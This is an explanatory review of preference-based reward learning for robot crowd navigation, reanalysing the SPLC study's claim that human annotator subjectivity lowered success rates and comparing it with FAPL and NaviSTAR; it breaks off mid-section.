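# Human-labelled preference rewards in robotics: annotator subjectivity, reward bias and task success

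## How people's comparisons become a robot's reward

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains robots and other software agents from people's judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, to maximise the total reward. Engineers usually write the reward formula by hand, but in the preference-based version a program works out a reward that fits people's comparisons. The method appeals to roboticists for tasks such as moving through a crowd, where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily write it down.

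### What a handcrafted reward leaves out

Wang, Wang and Min (2022) describe a typical handcrafted reward for crowd navigation in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*. The robot loses 0.25 for a collision, gains 1 for reaching its goal, receives a small penalty when it comes within 0.2 metres of a person, and otherwise gets zero. The penalty is −0.1 + d/2, where d is the distance in metres, so a robot 10 centimetres from someone loses 0.05 and a robot 20 centimetres away loses nothing. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) contains the same collision penalty, distance threshold and goal reward, and notes that researchers typically measure comfort by distance.

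A delivery robot crossing an office lobby where six people are walking might cut half a metre in front of a visitor, who has to stop short. The formula gives the robot no penalty, just as if it had waited. Yet *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) lists cutting people off among the behaviours that make them uncomfortable, along with unacceptable speed, jittery motion and unexpected head movements. Comfort is one of its eight principles, which also include safety, legibility and politeness, and the right balance between them depends on culture and setting. A delivery robot should arguably keep further from people than a guide robot does, and a hospital robot carrying an emergency drug can be less polite.

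A robot can also exploit an overly simple formula by finding an odd way to score well. Wang and colleagues give the example of robots that frequently turn 180 degrees to avoid collisions, which earns a high reward but unsettles the people nearby.

Engineers can write a richer formula. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) adds a reward term that surrounds each pedestrian with a graded field of discomfort, based on proxemics, the study of how much space people keep around themselves. In a simulated corridor, one navigation method's success rate barely changed with the extra term, rising from 72 to 74 percent, but the robot's average closest distance to a person in successful runs grew from 0.16 to 0.67 metres. The new term still covers only distance, however, and the engineers chose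 its weights. Learning the reward from people is an attempt to capture the rest of what matters to people without having to list it.

### From recorded clips to a trained policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) established the procedure that much later work follows for turning people's comparisons into a reward.

At every time step of a run, software records the state (the robot's position, speed and goal, and the positions of the six pedestrians) and the action the robot took. It then cuts the recordings into short segments. Christiano and colleagues used segments of one to two seconds.

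An annotator watches two segments. In segment A, the robot slows down and lets a visitor pass; in segment B, it speeds up and crosses in front of her. The annotator marks A as better, B as better or the two as equal, and the software stores the answer as a preference label of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5) respectively. If the annotator judges the segments impossible to compare, the pair is discarded. Contractors for Christiano and colleagues read one or two sentences about the task and then needed three to five seconds per pair. For a robot in a lobby, instructions that brief would leave each annotator to decide how much delay to accept for an extra half-metre of clearance.

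Researchers can choose which pairs to show annotators rather than picking them at random. Wang and colleagues sent annotators the pairs on which the current reward estimate was least certain. Those pairs yield the most information per answer, but they may well also be the close calls on which people disagree.

The labels then train a reward model, a neural network that takes in a state *s* and an action *a* and puts out a score $\hat r(s,a)$. Adding up the scores over each segment gives two totals, $R_A$ and $R_B$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the totals into a predicted probability that a person prefers A:

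$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}, \qquad R_A = \sum_{t \in A} \hat r(s_t, a_t)$$

If clip A's rewards total 1.5 and clip B's total 0.3, then $e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$ and $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$. The probability that a person prefers clip A, in which the robot waited, is therefore 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.35), or about 0.77. This probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so totals of 11.5 and 10.3 would also give 0.77. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

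Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the labels as well as possible, which means making the cross-entropy loss small:

$$L = -\sum_{(A,B,y)} \big[\, y_A \ln P(A \succ B) + y_B \ln P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

Here $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the two numbers in the label. If the annotator chose A, this pair adds −ln 0.77, about 0.26, to the loss. If she chose B, it adds −ln 0.23, about 1.47, and the training step raises clip B's score and lowers clip A's.

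The formula rests on two assumptions. The first is that people err mostly on close calls, so at a difference of 5, the predicted chance of a contrary answer is below 1 percent. Real annotators also make mistakes on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 percent of answers are random, which would lower the 0.77 above to about 0.74 and cap every prediction at 0.95. The second assumption is that all annotators judge by the same reward. If two annotators disagree about a pair because they want different things from a robot, their labels affect the fit just as they would if the clips were nearly equal.

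Once the reward model is ready, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy on its scores. The model scores every step the robot takes, but annotators have seen very few of those steps, so a human-labelled preference reward is mostly extrapolated from a small sample of judgements. Christiano and colleagues, for example, gathered feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment.

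Last, the researchers send the robot across the lobby many times and count how the runs end. Soualhi and colleagues define the success rate as the share of runs in which the robot reaches its goal, the collision rate as the share in which it hits a person, and the timeout rate as the share in which it runs out of time before reaching the goal. For one of their baseline policies, in a simulated crossing with fifteen pedestrians, these rates were 88, 11 and 1 percent. The rates do not show whether the visitor had to stop short, so Soualhi and colleagues report closeness and smoothness separately. When they raised the weight of their comfort term too far, the success rate fell because the robot avoided narrow gaps that it could have used. So if annotators prize clearance, a reward that matches their wishes exactly could, in principle, lower the robot's success rate.

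### Learning with and without new trials

In online reinforcement learning, the robot keeps acting while it learns. Christiano and colleagues used this approach, showing annotators new clips of the agent's behaviour as the policy changed so that they could mark down new ways of exploiting the learned reward. The researchers found that collecting labels during training improved performance and prevented this exploitation. Training a lobby robot online requires either a good simulator or letting a partly trained robot operate around people.

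Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings, which is cheaper and safer than running new trials. But the annotators judge only the recorded behaviour, so nobody sees what the learned reward encourages until the policy is finished.

Offline training has a problem that even a perfect reward would not fix. The algorithm estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward the robot can expect after taking it. The estimate is guesswork for actions that are not in the recordings, and a policy that seeks the highest value drifts towards actions whose value the algorithm has overestimated. A robot training online would try such an action, and the disappointing result would correct the estimate, but a robot training offline cannot try it. The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to the recorded data, which three widely used algorithms do in different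 ways.

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL) in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*. IQL estimates how good a situation is from the better actions recorded in it and never evaluates an action outside the recordings. It then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those whose estimated value is high for that situation.

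*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) presents conservative Q-learning (CQL), which adds a training term that lowers the estimated values of actions the policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. With a suitable weight on that term, the policy's overall estimated value stays below its true value, which removes much of the incentive to choose untried actions.

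*A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) proposed TD3+BC, which combines the online algorithm TD3 with behaviour cloning (BC), the imitation of recorded actions. It adds one term to TD3, a penalty on the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. A single weight sets how much estimated value the policy must gain to justify departing from the recordings.

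The three algorithms differ in how they limit how far a learned reward can move the policy away from the recorded behavior. The same flawed reward may therefore do more harm under one algorithm than another, and a gap in success rates that appears under only one of them may be due as much to the algorithm as to the labels.

### Subjectivity, noise and bias

People who write about unreliable labels often use one word for several different things, including annotator subjectivity and label noise. *Annotator subjectivity* is the part of a judgement that depends on who is judging and how the researchers ask. One annotator likes a robot that passes her briskly at 60 centimetres and gets out of the way, another wants it to stop until she has gone by, and neither is mistaken. *Label noise* consists of random errors unrelated to what the clips show, as when an annotator hits the wrong key on one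 pair in twenty. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) separates the two in its simulations by giving each simulated user their own reward function and then flipping a fraction of the labels at random.

*Systematic label bias* means errors that go in the same direction for certain kinds of behaviour or certain annotators. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated annotators, includes a short-sighted annotator who gives more weight to the end of each clip. A person who judged this way would overlook a robot cutting off a visitor in the first half-second if the clip ended with the robot on open floor.

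Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, express the difference mathematically. They write N(A, B) for the probability that the label on a pair of segments is wrong. If N is the same for every pair, the errors are plain noise. If N varies with the contents of the segments, they call the errors feature-dependent noise, for instance when annotators err more often on two similar clips or overlook a small object. Only some of this noise is bias in the sense used here. An annotator who keeps missing the same detail will keep favouring the same behaviour, but mistakes on near-identical clips can go either way.

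*Reward bias* is a lasting difference between the learned reward and the intended one that more labels of the same kind would not remove. It is a property of the fitted reward, not of any single label. Random labelling errors mostly average out as labels accumulate, but errors in a consistent direction remain. In the lobby example, if annotators remember only how clips end, ten thousand more of their labels would still leave the reward model scoring the robot that cuts in too highly. If annotators want different things, somebody has to decide whether the intended reward is their average, the wishes of the people in the lobby or those of the building's owner before anyone can call the learned reward biased.

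### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement between annotators is easy to overrate, because two people who toss coins over pairs of clips will agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes the result as the proportion of agreement that remains after chance agreement is removed.

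Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs from the lobby, with no ties. Both choose clip A in 40 pairs and both choose clip B in 35, so $p_o$ is 0.75. The first annotator chose A in 50 pairs overall and the second in 55. If their choices were unrelated, we would expect them to agree on 0.50 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.50 of the pairs. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.5, halfway between chance and full agreement.

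The same raw agreement can give a very different kappa if one answer dominates. Suppose the annotators instead judge single clips as polite or rude, each calls 80 percent polite, and they again agree on 75 percent. Chance agreement is now 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa drops to about 0.22. Kappas from studies that asked different questions are therefore hard to compare.

Kappa measures only how consistently annotators agree with each other, so two annotators who both forget the start of every clip can agree closely and both be wrong. Nor can a low kappa distinguish annotators who want different things from annotators who press the wrong key. Showing each annotator the same pairs twice helps to separate these cases. An annotator who repeats her own answers but contradicts a colleague's has a stable view, while one who contradicts herself is probably guessing or has changed her mind.

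### The claims to be tested

In *SPLC*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute a lower success rate with human labels to the annotators' subjectivity. This explanation combines three claims, each requiring a different kind of evidence.

1. Judgements vary: different people, or the same people under different instructions, give different labels to the same pairs of segments. Kappa and repeated questions can test this without any robot training at all.
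2. The variation distorts the reward: the fitted reward model departs from the intended reward in a way that further labels would not repair. A test needs an intended reward to compare against, which researchers have in simulation and seldom have for real people.
3. The distorted reward lowers success: a robot trained on it collides or times out more often than it otherwise would. A test needs policies that share the recordings, the number of labels and the algorithm, and differ only in the distortion.

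A low success rate alone cannot establish that annotators' subjectivity biased the reward and caused the robot to fail. The same rate could result from too few labels, clips too short to judge, or annotators who consistently value clearance over speed.

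## Human labels against rule-generated labels in crowd navigation

Chen and colleagues released the study behind the subjectivity claim in July 2026. Their method, Social Preference Learning for Crowd Robot Navigation (SPLC), replaces the annotator with a short program that labels pairs of segments by fixed criteria. They trained robots on the reward learned from these labels and on three others, one learned from human labels, and counted how often each robot got through a simulated crowd. The human labels were a baseline that the program was meant to outperform, which may be why the researchers describe them so briefly.

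### One set of recordings, four rewards

In the simulator, six pedestrians start inside a circle with a radius of 4 metres and walk towards the opposite side. A program called ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance) steers them around one another. Each pedestrian who arrives gets a new random destination at once, so the crowd never thins out.

Chen and colleagues recorded 500,000 transitions there. Each transition covers one time step and consists of the state, the robot's action and the next state. They chose recordings of medium quality, in which the robot reached its goal in 76.2 percent of runs, hit someone in 23.6 percent and timed out in 0.2 percent. Successful runs took 11.7 seconds on average. A policy that only copied the recordings should therefore succeed in about three-quarters of runs.

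The handcrafted reward follows a formula from *Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors* (Mun, Itkina and colleagues, 2022). The robot gains 10 for reaching its goal and loses 5 for a collision. When it is within 0.25 metres of a person, it receives 2.5(*d* − 0.25), where *d* is the distance in metres, so at 0.1 metres it loses 0.375. At all other steps, it receives twice the distance it has moved closer to the goal.

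For the human-labelled preference reward, Chen and colleagues cite the method that *NaviSTAR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used to train a crowd-navigation robot. A third reward is meant to withstand corrupted labels. It uses a technique from Heo and colleagues that adds blends of existing preferences to the training data, according to *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025). The fourth reward, SPLC's own, is learned from rule-generated labels.

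SPLC's reward model is a preference transformer, a small attention-based network that reads a whole segment before scoring its steps. The reward models are set to use 2,000 pairs of segments, each 15 time steps long. Mun and colleagues collected four frames a second in a similar simulator. At that rate, a segment would last just under four seconds, about a third of a typical successful run.

Chen and colleagues trained a policy on each reward with each of three offline algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3+BC), then ran each of the twelve policies through 500 test cases.

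### How the rule labels a pair

The program works through its criteria in a fixed order.

1. It checks for collisions. If the robot hits someone in one segment and not in the other, the collision-free segment gets 0.9 and the other gets 0.1, and the program moves on to the next pair.
2. If neither segment contains a collision, or both do, the program compares progress towards the goal. The segment with more progress starts at 0.7 and the other at 0.3. Equal progress gives 0.5 each.
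3. It then adjusts these numbers for exposure to risk, subtracting an amount α from the first segment's share and adding it to the second's. A positive α counts against the first segment and a negative α counts in its favour.

Suppose that in segment A the robot cuts through a gap between two people and gets 2 metres closer to its goal, while in segment B it goes around them and gets 1.5 metres closer. Nobody is hit. A has made more progress, so the label starts at (0.7, 0.3). If A's tighter passage produces an α of 0.1, the final label is

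$$y = (0.7 - 0.1,\; 0.3 + 0.1) = (0.6,\; 0.4)$$

The program's label still slightly favours the robot that cut through, and α would have to exceed 0.2 to reverse the preference. If the robot in A had brushed against someone, the label would have been (0.1, 0.9) no matter how much progress it had made.

These fractions determine how far apart the reward model should score the two segments. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of (0.6, 0.4) fits best when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The best-fitting difference is 0.85 for a label of (0.7, 0.3) and 2.20 for a collision label. By choosing 0.9 and 0.7, the researchers therefore decided that avoiding a collision should count about two and a half times as much as making better progress. Their program will label the same pair the same way every time, but this consistency is no evidence that people in a crowd would share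 these priorities.

### The results

| Algorithm | Reward | Success | Collision | Timeout | Average time |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IQL | Handcrafted | 93.4% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 11.95 s |
| IQL | Human-labelled | 93.2% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 11.10 s |
| IQL | Corruption-robust | 92.2% | 7.8% | 0.0% | 11.06 s |
| IQL | Rule-generated | 94.6% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 11.37 s |
| CQL | Handcrafted | 36.4% | 63.6% | 0.0% | 11.05 s |
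| CQL | Human-labelled | 82.6% | 17.4% | 0.0% | 10.86 s |
| CQL | Corruption-robust | 86.2% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 10.75 s |
| CQL | Rule-generated | 95.4% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 11.18 s |
| TD3+BC | Handcrafted | 82.4% | 13.0% | 4.6% | 13.70 s |
| TD3+BC | Human-labelled | 62.2% | 7.0% | 30.8% | 16.74 s |
| TD3+BC | Corruption-robust | 79.0% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 14.63 s |
| TD3+BC | Rule-generated | 90.6% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 11.90 s |

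The rule-generated labels produced the highest success rate under every algorithm, and only they kept it above 90 percent throughout. Under IQL, however, the robot trained on human labels finished 0.27 seconds sooner on average, and under TD3+BC it hit slightly fewer people. These figures, which Chen and colleagues report themselves, contradict their claim that the rule-generated labels improved every measure under IQL and gave the best result on every measure under TD3+BC.

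The robot trained on human labels succeeded less often than the one trained on rule-generated labels, and the size of the gap depended heavily on the algorithm. The gap was 1.4 percentage points with IQL (7 of 500 test runs), 12.8 with CQL (64 runs) and 28.4 with TD3+BC (142 runs).

### Chance in the test cases and in training

Some of each gap could come from the luck of the test cases. An approximate 95 percent interval for the difference between two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured over *n* independent runs, is

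$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For IQL, $p_1$ is 0.946, $p_2$ is 0.932 and *n* is 500. The square root is about 0.015, so the margin is ±3.0 points. The table below applies the formula to each algorithm and compares the human-labelled reward with the handcrafted one.

| Algorithm | Rule minus human (points) | 95% interval | Human minus handcrafted (points) | 95% interval |
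|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IQL | +1.4 | −1.6 to +4.4 | −0.2 | −3.3 to +2.9 |
| CQL | +12.8 | +9.0 to +16.6 | +46.2 | +40.8 to +51.6 |
| TD3+BC | +28.4 | +23.4 to +33.4 | −20.2 | −25.6 to −14.8 |

The IQL gap is compatible with no difference at all. The other two are far too large to blame on the test cases.

A case-by-case comparison might sharpen the IQL result. Chen and colleagues plot the paths of different robots in identical scenarios, so all the policies may have faced the same 500 cases. If so, the informative cases are those that one robot passed and the other failed. The rule-trained robot failed 27 times and the human-label robot 34 times, but the published totals don't show how many failures the two shared. If all 27 were among the 34, the seven remaining cases would all favour the rule, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 2 percent of the time. If the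 two robots mostly failed in different cases, a difference of seven would mean very little.

These intervals leave out a larger source of uncertainty, the variation between training runs. Training a policy involves random choices, such as the network's starting weights, so a second run on the same reward can produce a better or worse robot. The results table gives a single figure for each combination and no spread across training runs. *TASC* (2026), another crowd-navigation study, trained one comparison policy only once and so called the comparison merely indicative, although the success rates differed by as much as 4 points.

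*Learning Agile Navigation in Crowded Environments for Quadruped Robots* (2026) gives some idea of how much training runs can vary. The researchers trained the same policy with eight random seeds. In the training environment, its success rate averaged 77.5 percent, with a standard deviation of about 2 points across seeds. The standard deviation rose to 6.4 points in a simulated office, where obstacles blocked more of the robot's view.

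If the SPLC policies varied by 2 points, two single training runs on equally good rewards would usually land within 6 points of each other, and the CQL gap of 12.8 points would be hard to explain by chance. If they varied by 6.4 points, two such runs would usually land within about 18 points of each other. Chance could then explain the CQL gap, but the TD3+BC gap of 28.4 points would still be hard to explain that way.

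Those quadruped policies did not learn offline from a learned reward, so the comparison is loose. Offline training can be much less stable. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) includes five CQL runs with different seeds. One ended 17 percent above the baseline's average immediate reward and another 226 percent below it, although all five scored similarly on an estimate of long-run value. TD3+BC varied far less on immediate reward, from about 1 percent above the baseline to 12 percent below.

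A few repeats might not be enough either. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found that comparing simple averages of five runs per task on a standard set of Atari games makes a useless change look like an improvement more than half the time. The TD3+BC gap is therefore the strongest evidence in the SPLC study that this human-labelled reward performed worse than the rule-generated one.

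### Collisions with one algorithm, timeouts with another

Under CQL, the robot trained on human labels succeeded less often than the rule-trained robot only because it collided more. It hit someone in 87 of its 500 runs, against 23 for the rule-trained robot, and neither ever timed out. The human-trained robot's successful runs were a little quicker. In the example Chen and colleagues plot, it passes too close to pedestrians and tends to push through where the rule-trained robot goes around.

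Under TD3+BC, the robot trained on human labels failed in the opposite way. It timed out in 154 runs, compared with 10 for the rule-trained robot, and had 35 collisions, compared with 37. Chen and colleagues describe the human-label policy as overly conservative. The robot in the recordings timed out in only 0.2 percent of runs, so the policy did not learn to hesitate by copying it. The policy succeeded in 62.2 percent of runs, 14 percentage points below the success rate in the recordings.

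Chen and colleagues' procedure suggests that they fitted one human-labelled reward and used it for all three algorithms. If so, the same reward made one robot too bold and another too timid. No single bias among the annotators explains both results. Overvaluing clearance might produce a robot that waits too long, while impatience might produce one that barges through. The algorithm must have strongly affected how the reward translated into behaviour.

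Fitting a reward to comparisons also leaves its overall level undetermined, which can affect timeouts. All the segments have the same length, so adding a constant to every step's score changes no predicted preference. But complete runs differ in length. If the network's scores are 0.1 too high at every step, a run that reaches the goal in 45 steps collects an extra 4.5, while one that lasts 120 steps collects an extra 12, which gives the robot an incentive to take longer. Scores that are too low give it an incentive to end the run quickly, even by colliding.

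Neither human labels nor rule-generated labels determine this constant. Researchers can set it by shifting the scores after training the reward model; otherwise, it may depend on details such as the network's starting weights. Such a shift could have contributed to the 154 timeouts even if no annotator judged badly. It would not also explain the collisions under CQL unless the two algorithms reacted to it differently.

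### What the handcrafted reward shows about the explanation

Chen and colleagues make the subjectivity claim in their discussion of IQL, the algorithm with the smallest gap. The human-labelled reward trailed the handcrafted one there by a single run in 500, a difference compatible with zero. They explain the larger deficits more vaguely, citing "insufficient reward accuracy" under CQL and "insufficient reward modeling" under TD3+BC. Subjectivity could explain both, but so could too few labels or a poorly fitted network.

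It is harder to blame annotators for the pattern as a whole because the handcrafted reward, an engineer's formula that involved no annotators, produced the worst result in the study, a success rate of 36.4 percent under CQL. The human-labelled reward did 46 points better than the handcrafted one under CQL but 20 points worse under TD3+BC. With the remaining algorithm, there was no measurable difference between the two.

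The formula also rewards much the same things as SPLC's labelling program: reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, keeping a distance and making progress. But under CQL, the robot trained on the program's labels had a success rate 59 percentage points higher. The two rewards differ mainly in form. Mun and colleagues' formula gives large rewards at rare events and small ones in between, while a network fitted to labels spreads its scores over all the steps. Chen and colleagues suggest that the handcrafted reward did badly under TD3+BC because it doesn't amplify the differences between good and bad behaviour enough. If the form of a reward can shift the success rate by tens of points while its criteria stay roughly the same, a difference in form could also explain much of the gap between human and rule-generated labels.

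### A rule that resembles the test

The labelling program's first two criteria, collisions and progress to the goal, are close to the definition of a successful run, so the program applies something very like the success measure to a few seconds of behaviour at a time. A robot trained on its labels is therefore trained on nearly the same criteria used to evaluate it. This puts labels from annotators who care about other things at a disadvantage when robots are compared on success.

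In the lobby example, an annotator may prefer the robot that let the visitor pass, while the program gives the higher rank to the one that made more progress, unless its risk adjustment is large enough to reverse the label. Labels like the annotator's can lower the robot's success rate by causing more timeouts, even if all the annotators agree. They would be biased only if the intended reward were the success measure.

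This problem arises whenever researchers derive labels from criteria close to those of the final test and then compare them with people's judgements. A higher success rate shows that the rule better teaches what the test measures. Chen and colleagues also conclude that their rule captures broad social norms more faithfully, but supporting that conclusion would require a measure that favours neither source of labels, such as ratings from people who encounter the robots.

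The SPLC results table doesn't include a measure of how close the robots come to people. The evidence that the rule-trained robots behave more considerately consists of a few plotted paths. Even a simple measure of closeness would have helped, such as either of the two in *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance*: how often the robot comes within 0.5 metres of someone without colliding, and its average closest distance to a person.

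Success rates can also hide unintended behaviour. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) re-examined successful runs on a widely used crowd benchmark and found that the robot had left the intended workspace in 16 to 32 percent of them, depending on the method. Chen and colleagues built their own simulator, which may not allow this, but the finding is a reason to measure more than success rate.

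The similarity between the rule and the test does not excuse all of the human-labelled reward's poor results. Few people would want a robot that fails to arrive in almost a third of its runs and has a collision rate of 17.4 percent. Annotators might have contributed to the timeouts unintentionally because they saw only 15 steps at a time. A four-second hesitation can look considerate in a short clip, but the clip would not show that the robot kept hesitating until time ran out.

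The program labels segments of the same length, but its second criterion penalises a robot for standing still. Telling annotators to favour progress whenever both segments look safe would have made the comparison fairer.

### Graded labels and all-or-nothing choices

The rule-generated labels probably also carry more information than the human ones. The method that Chen and colleagues cite for their human baseline records only which segment won, or that neither did. An annotator who rejects a robot for hitting someone and one who slightly prefers one smooth path to another both produce a label of (1, 0). SPLC's program would give 0.9 in the first case and perhaps 0.6 or 0.7 in the second, so its labels also show how much the difference matters.

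All-or-nothing labels also affect the fitting. With a label of (0.7, 0.3), the loss is smallest when the scores differ by 0.85, so training stops pushing them apart at that point, whereas with a label of (1, 0) the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. The published settings call for 10,000 training steps with 256 pairs in each, so the network sees each of the 2,000 pairs about 1,280 times. If Chen and colleagues used those settings for the human labels, the network could easily have exaggerated slight preferences and memorised mistakes. The settings include two common safeguards, dropout and weight decay, which reduce this risk but do not remove it.

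A simple experiment would separate the effect of grading from the effect of the labels' source. The researchers could round every rule-generated label to (1, 0) or (0, 1), retrain the robots and measure how much of the advantage remained. If the success rate under TD3+BC fell from 90.6 percent to somewhere near 62, the annotators would explain little of the gap. The reverse experiment would use disagreement between annotators to grade the human labels. Ten people would judge each pair, and a pair on which seven chose A would be labelled (0.7, 0.3).

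Under TD3+BC, the corruption-robust baseline had a success rate 16.8 points higher than the human-labelled reward, with an approximate 95 percent interval of 11.2 to 22.4. It was 3.6 points higher under CQL and 1.0 point lower under IQL, but both intervals include zero. If the baseline reward was learned from the same human labels, the TD3+BC result would suggest that more than half of the 28-point gap comes from how the network learns from imperfect labels.

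An improvement would still not show that the labels contained errors, because the technique also softens all-or-nothing choices, and that alone could have helped. For example, blending a pair labelled (1, 0) with one labelled (0, 1) produces an intermediate label. The robot's results were also mixed. Its timeouts fell from 30.8 to 8.4 percent, but its collisions rose from 7.0 to 12.6 percent, and it succeeded slightly less often than the robot with the handcrafted reward.

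### Where the human labels came from

Chen and colleagues describe the baseline only as a reward function derived from human-labelled preference data, and cite *NaviSTAR*. They do not report the number of annotators or how well they agreed, and their account of the experiments does not include the annotators' instructions. In *NaviSTAR*, more than ten supervisors gave 5,000 preferences, but for a robot that learned online in a larger space with a different crowd. Those labels would fit the SPLC recordings poorly, and the 2,000 pairs in the published settings suggest that the baseline used a new set of labels.

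It matters who made that set, because human labels in robotics do not always come from recruited volunteers. For *Preference Transformer* (2023), which introduced the type of reward model used in SPLC, the researchers labelled the data themselves because they knew the tasks well and considered crowdsourced feedback potentially noisy. If one member of Chen's team labelled all 2,000 pairs, that person's taste and mistakes could have distorted the reward, but disagreement between annotators could not. If ten people labelled 200 pairs each, their differences could have affected the reward, but nobody could measure those differences unless some pairs went to more than one person.

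Chen and colleagues link to a public code repository. A label file with a code for each annotator and some repeated pairs would be enough to calculate kappa. Running the labelling program on the same pairs would be just as useful, since it would show whether the annotators departed from the rule at random or consistently favoured some other behaviour, such as giving people more room.

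## Navigation robots that improved with human labels

Most other trials of human labels in navigation have produced better robots. In 2022, Wang and colleagues taught a robot to cross simulated crowds using FAPL (feedback-efficient active preference learning). An overlapping team extended the method a year later in *NaviSTAR*, the study that Chen and colleagues cite for their human-labelled baseline. Researchers at the University of Maryland then worked with real robots. In *HALO* (2025), Seneviratne, An and colleagues learned a reward from yes-or-no answers about camera images, and in *CHOP* (2026) they collected more than a million comparisons between paths.

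These results are compatible with SPLC's because the comparisons differ. All four studies compared human labels with a handcrafted reward or with policies trained on recorded driving, and none compared them with better labels. Human labels can outperform those baselines and still contain a bias that hurts performance. Under CQL, for example, SPLC's human-labelled reward did much better than the handcrafted one but worse than the rule-generated labels. Researchers who had run only the first comparison would have reported a large success for human labels.

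| Study | Labellers | Labels | Compared with | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAPL | 10 raters | 1,500 comparisons | Handcrafted reward, different networks | 500 simulated runs per crowd size; 10 participants |
| NaviSTAR | More than 10 supervisors | 5,000 comparisons | Handcrafted reward, same network | 500 simulated runs per setting; 8 participants |
| HALO | Number not reported | Answers covering about 107,000 camera frames | Handcrafted reward using LiDAR | 10 real runs per method and scene |
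| CHOP | 8 annotators, 2 per scene | 1.13 million comparisons | The same policies before the extra training | 45 real runs per training method |

### Keeping clear of simulated pedestrians

FAPL's ten raters were students or professionals in robotics. They compared segments of 35 steps, about 15 seconds each, which is long enough to show a whole encounter with a pedestrian. The robot had to cross a space of 22 by 20 metres and could see only a 90-degree cone in front of it. Wang and colleagues made the robot invisible to the simulated pedestrians so that it could not learn to force them out of its way.

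The experiments compared FAPL with three earlier learning methods, CADRL, SARL and RGL, which all used the handcrafted formula that penalises the robot for coming within 0.2 metres of a person. Each policy ran in 500 new scenarios with five pedestrians, 500 with ten and 500 with fifteen. With five pedestrians, CADRL and SARL had success rates close to FAPL's, but FAPL outperformed them as the number of pedestrians increased.

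The difference in discomfort was much larger. The table shows the share of time each robot spent too close to someone, defined as within 0.3 metres.

| Method | Source of reward | 5 pedestrians | 10 pedestrians | 15 pedestrians |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CADRL | Handcrafted | 20.3% | 25.8% | 43.5% |
| SARL | Handcrafted | 13.7% | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| RGL | Handcrafted | 28.8% | 35.4% | 47.4% |
| APL | Human labels | 2.9% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
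| FAPL | Human labels and demonstrations | 1.8% | 2.5% | 4.8% |

The robots trained on human labels kept this clearance without being slow. With fifteen pedestrians, FAPL took 34.1 seconds on average, against 38.7 for SARL. RGL was slightly quicker at 32.7 seconds but spent almost half its time too close to people.

Part of the gap in discomfort arises because the handcrafted formula and the test use different distance thresholds. The formula gives no penalty beyond 0.2 metres, while the test counts every moment the robot spends within 0.3 metres of a person. A robot that passed people at 0.25 metres would therefore lose no reward but still score badly. Raising the formula's threshold to 0.3 metres would have been an easy way to find out how much of the improvement depended on human labels.

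FAPL also differed from the three older methods in more than its reward. It used soft actor-critic (SAC), a learning algorithm that reuses past experience, while the older methods kept their own networks and training procedures. The narrow field of view also hurt RGL's performance, because its designers had assumed that the robot could see all around it and measure pedestrians' speeds precisely.

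FAPL also had the advantage of 500 demonstrations, which its developers recorded by steering the simulated robot with a keyboard. The raters judged these alongside the robot's own attempts, so they could compare those attempts with good driving. APL, a version without the demonstrations or FAPL's initial exploration phase, still spent only 6.1 percent of its time too close to people in the largest crowd. The demonstrations therefore explain little of the advantage over SARL, but the change of algorithm could explain some of it.

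### The same network with two rewards

NaviSTAR included a better-controlled comparison. Its main novelty was a transformer network that tracks how pedestrians influence one another over time. To separate the network's contribution to performance from that of the learned reward, Wang and colleagues also trained the transformer with a handcrafted reward. They also used human preferences to train a version of SRNN, an older network that normally learns from a handcrafted reward.

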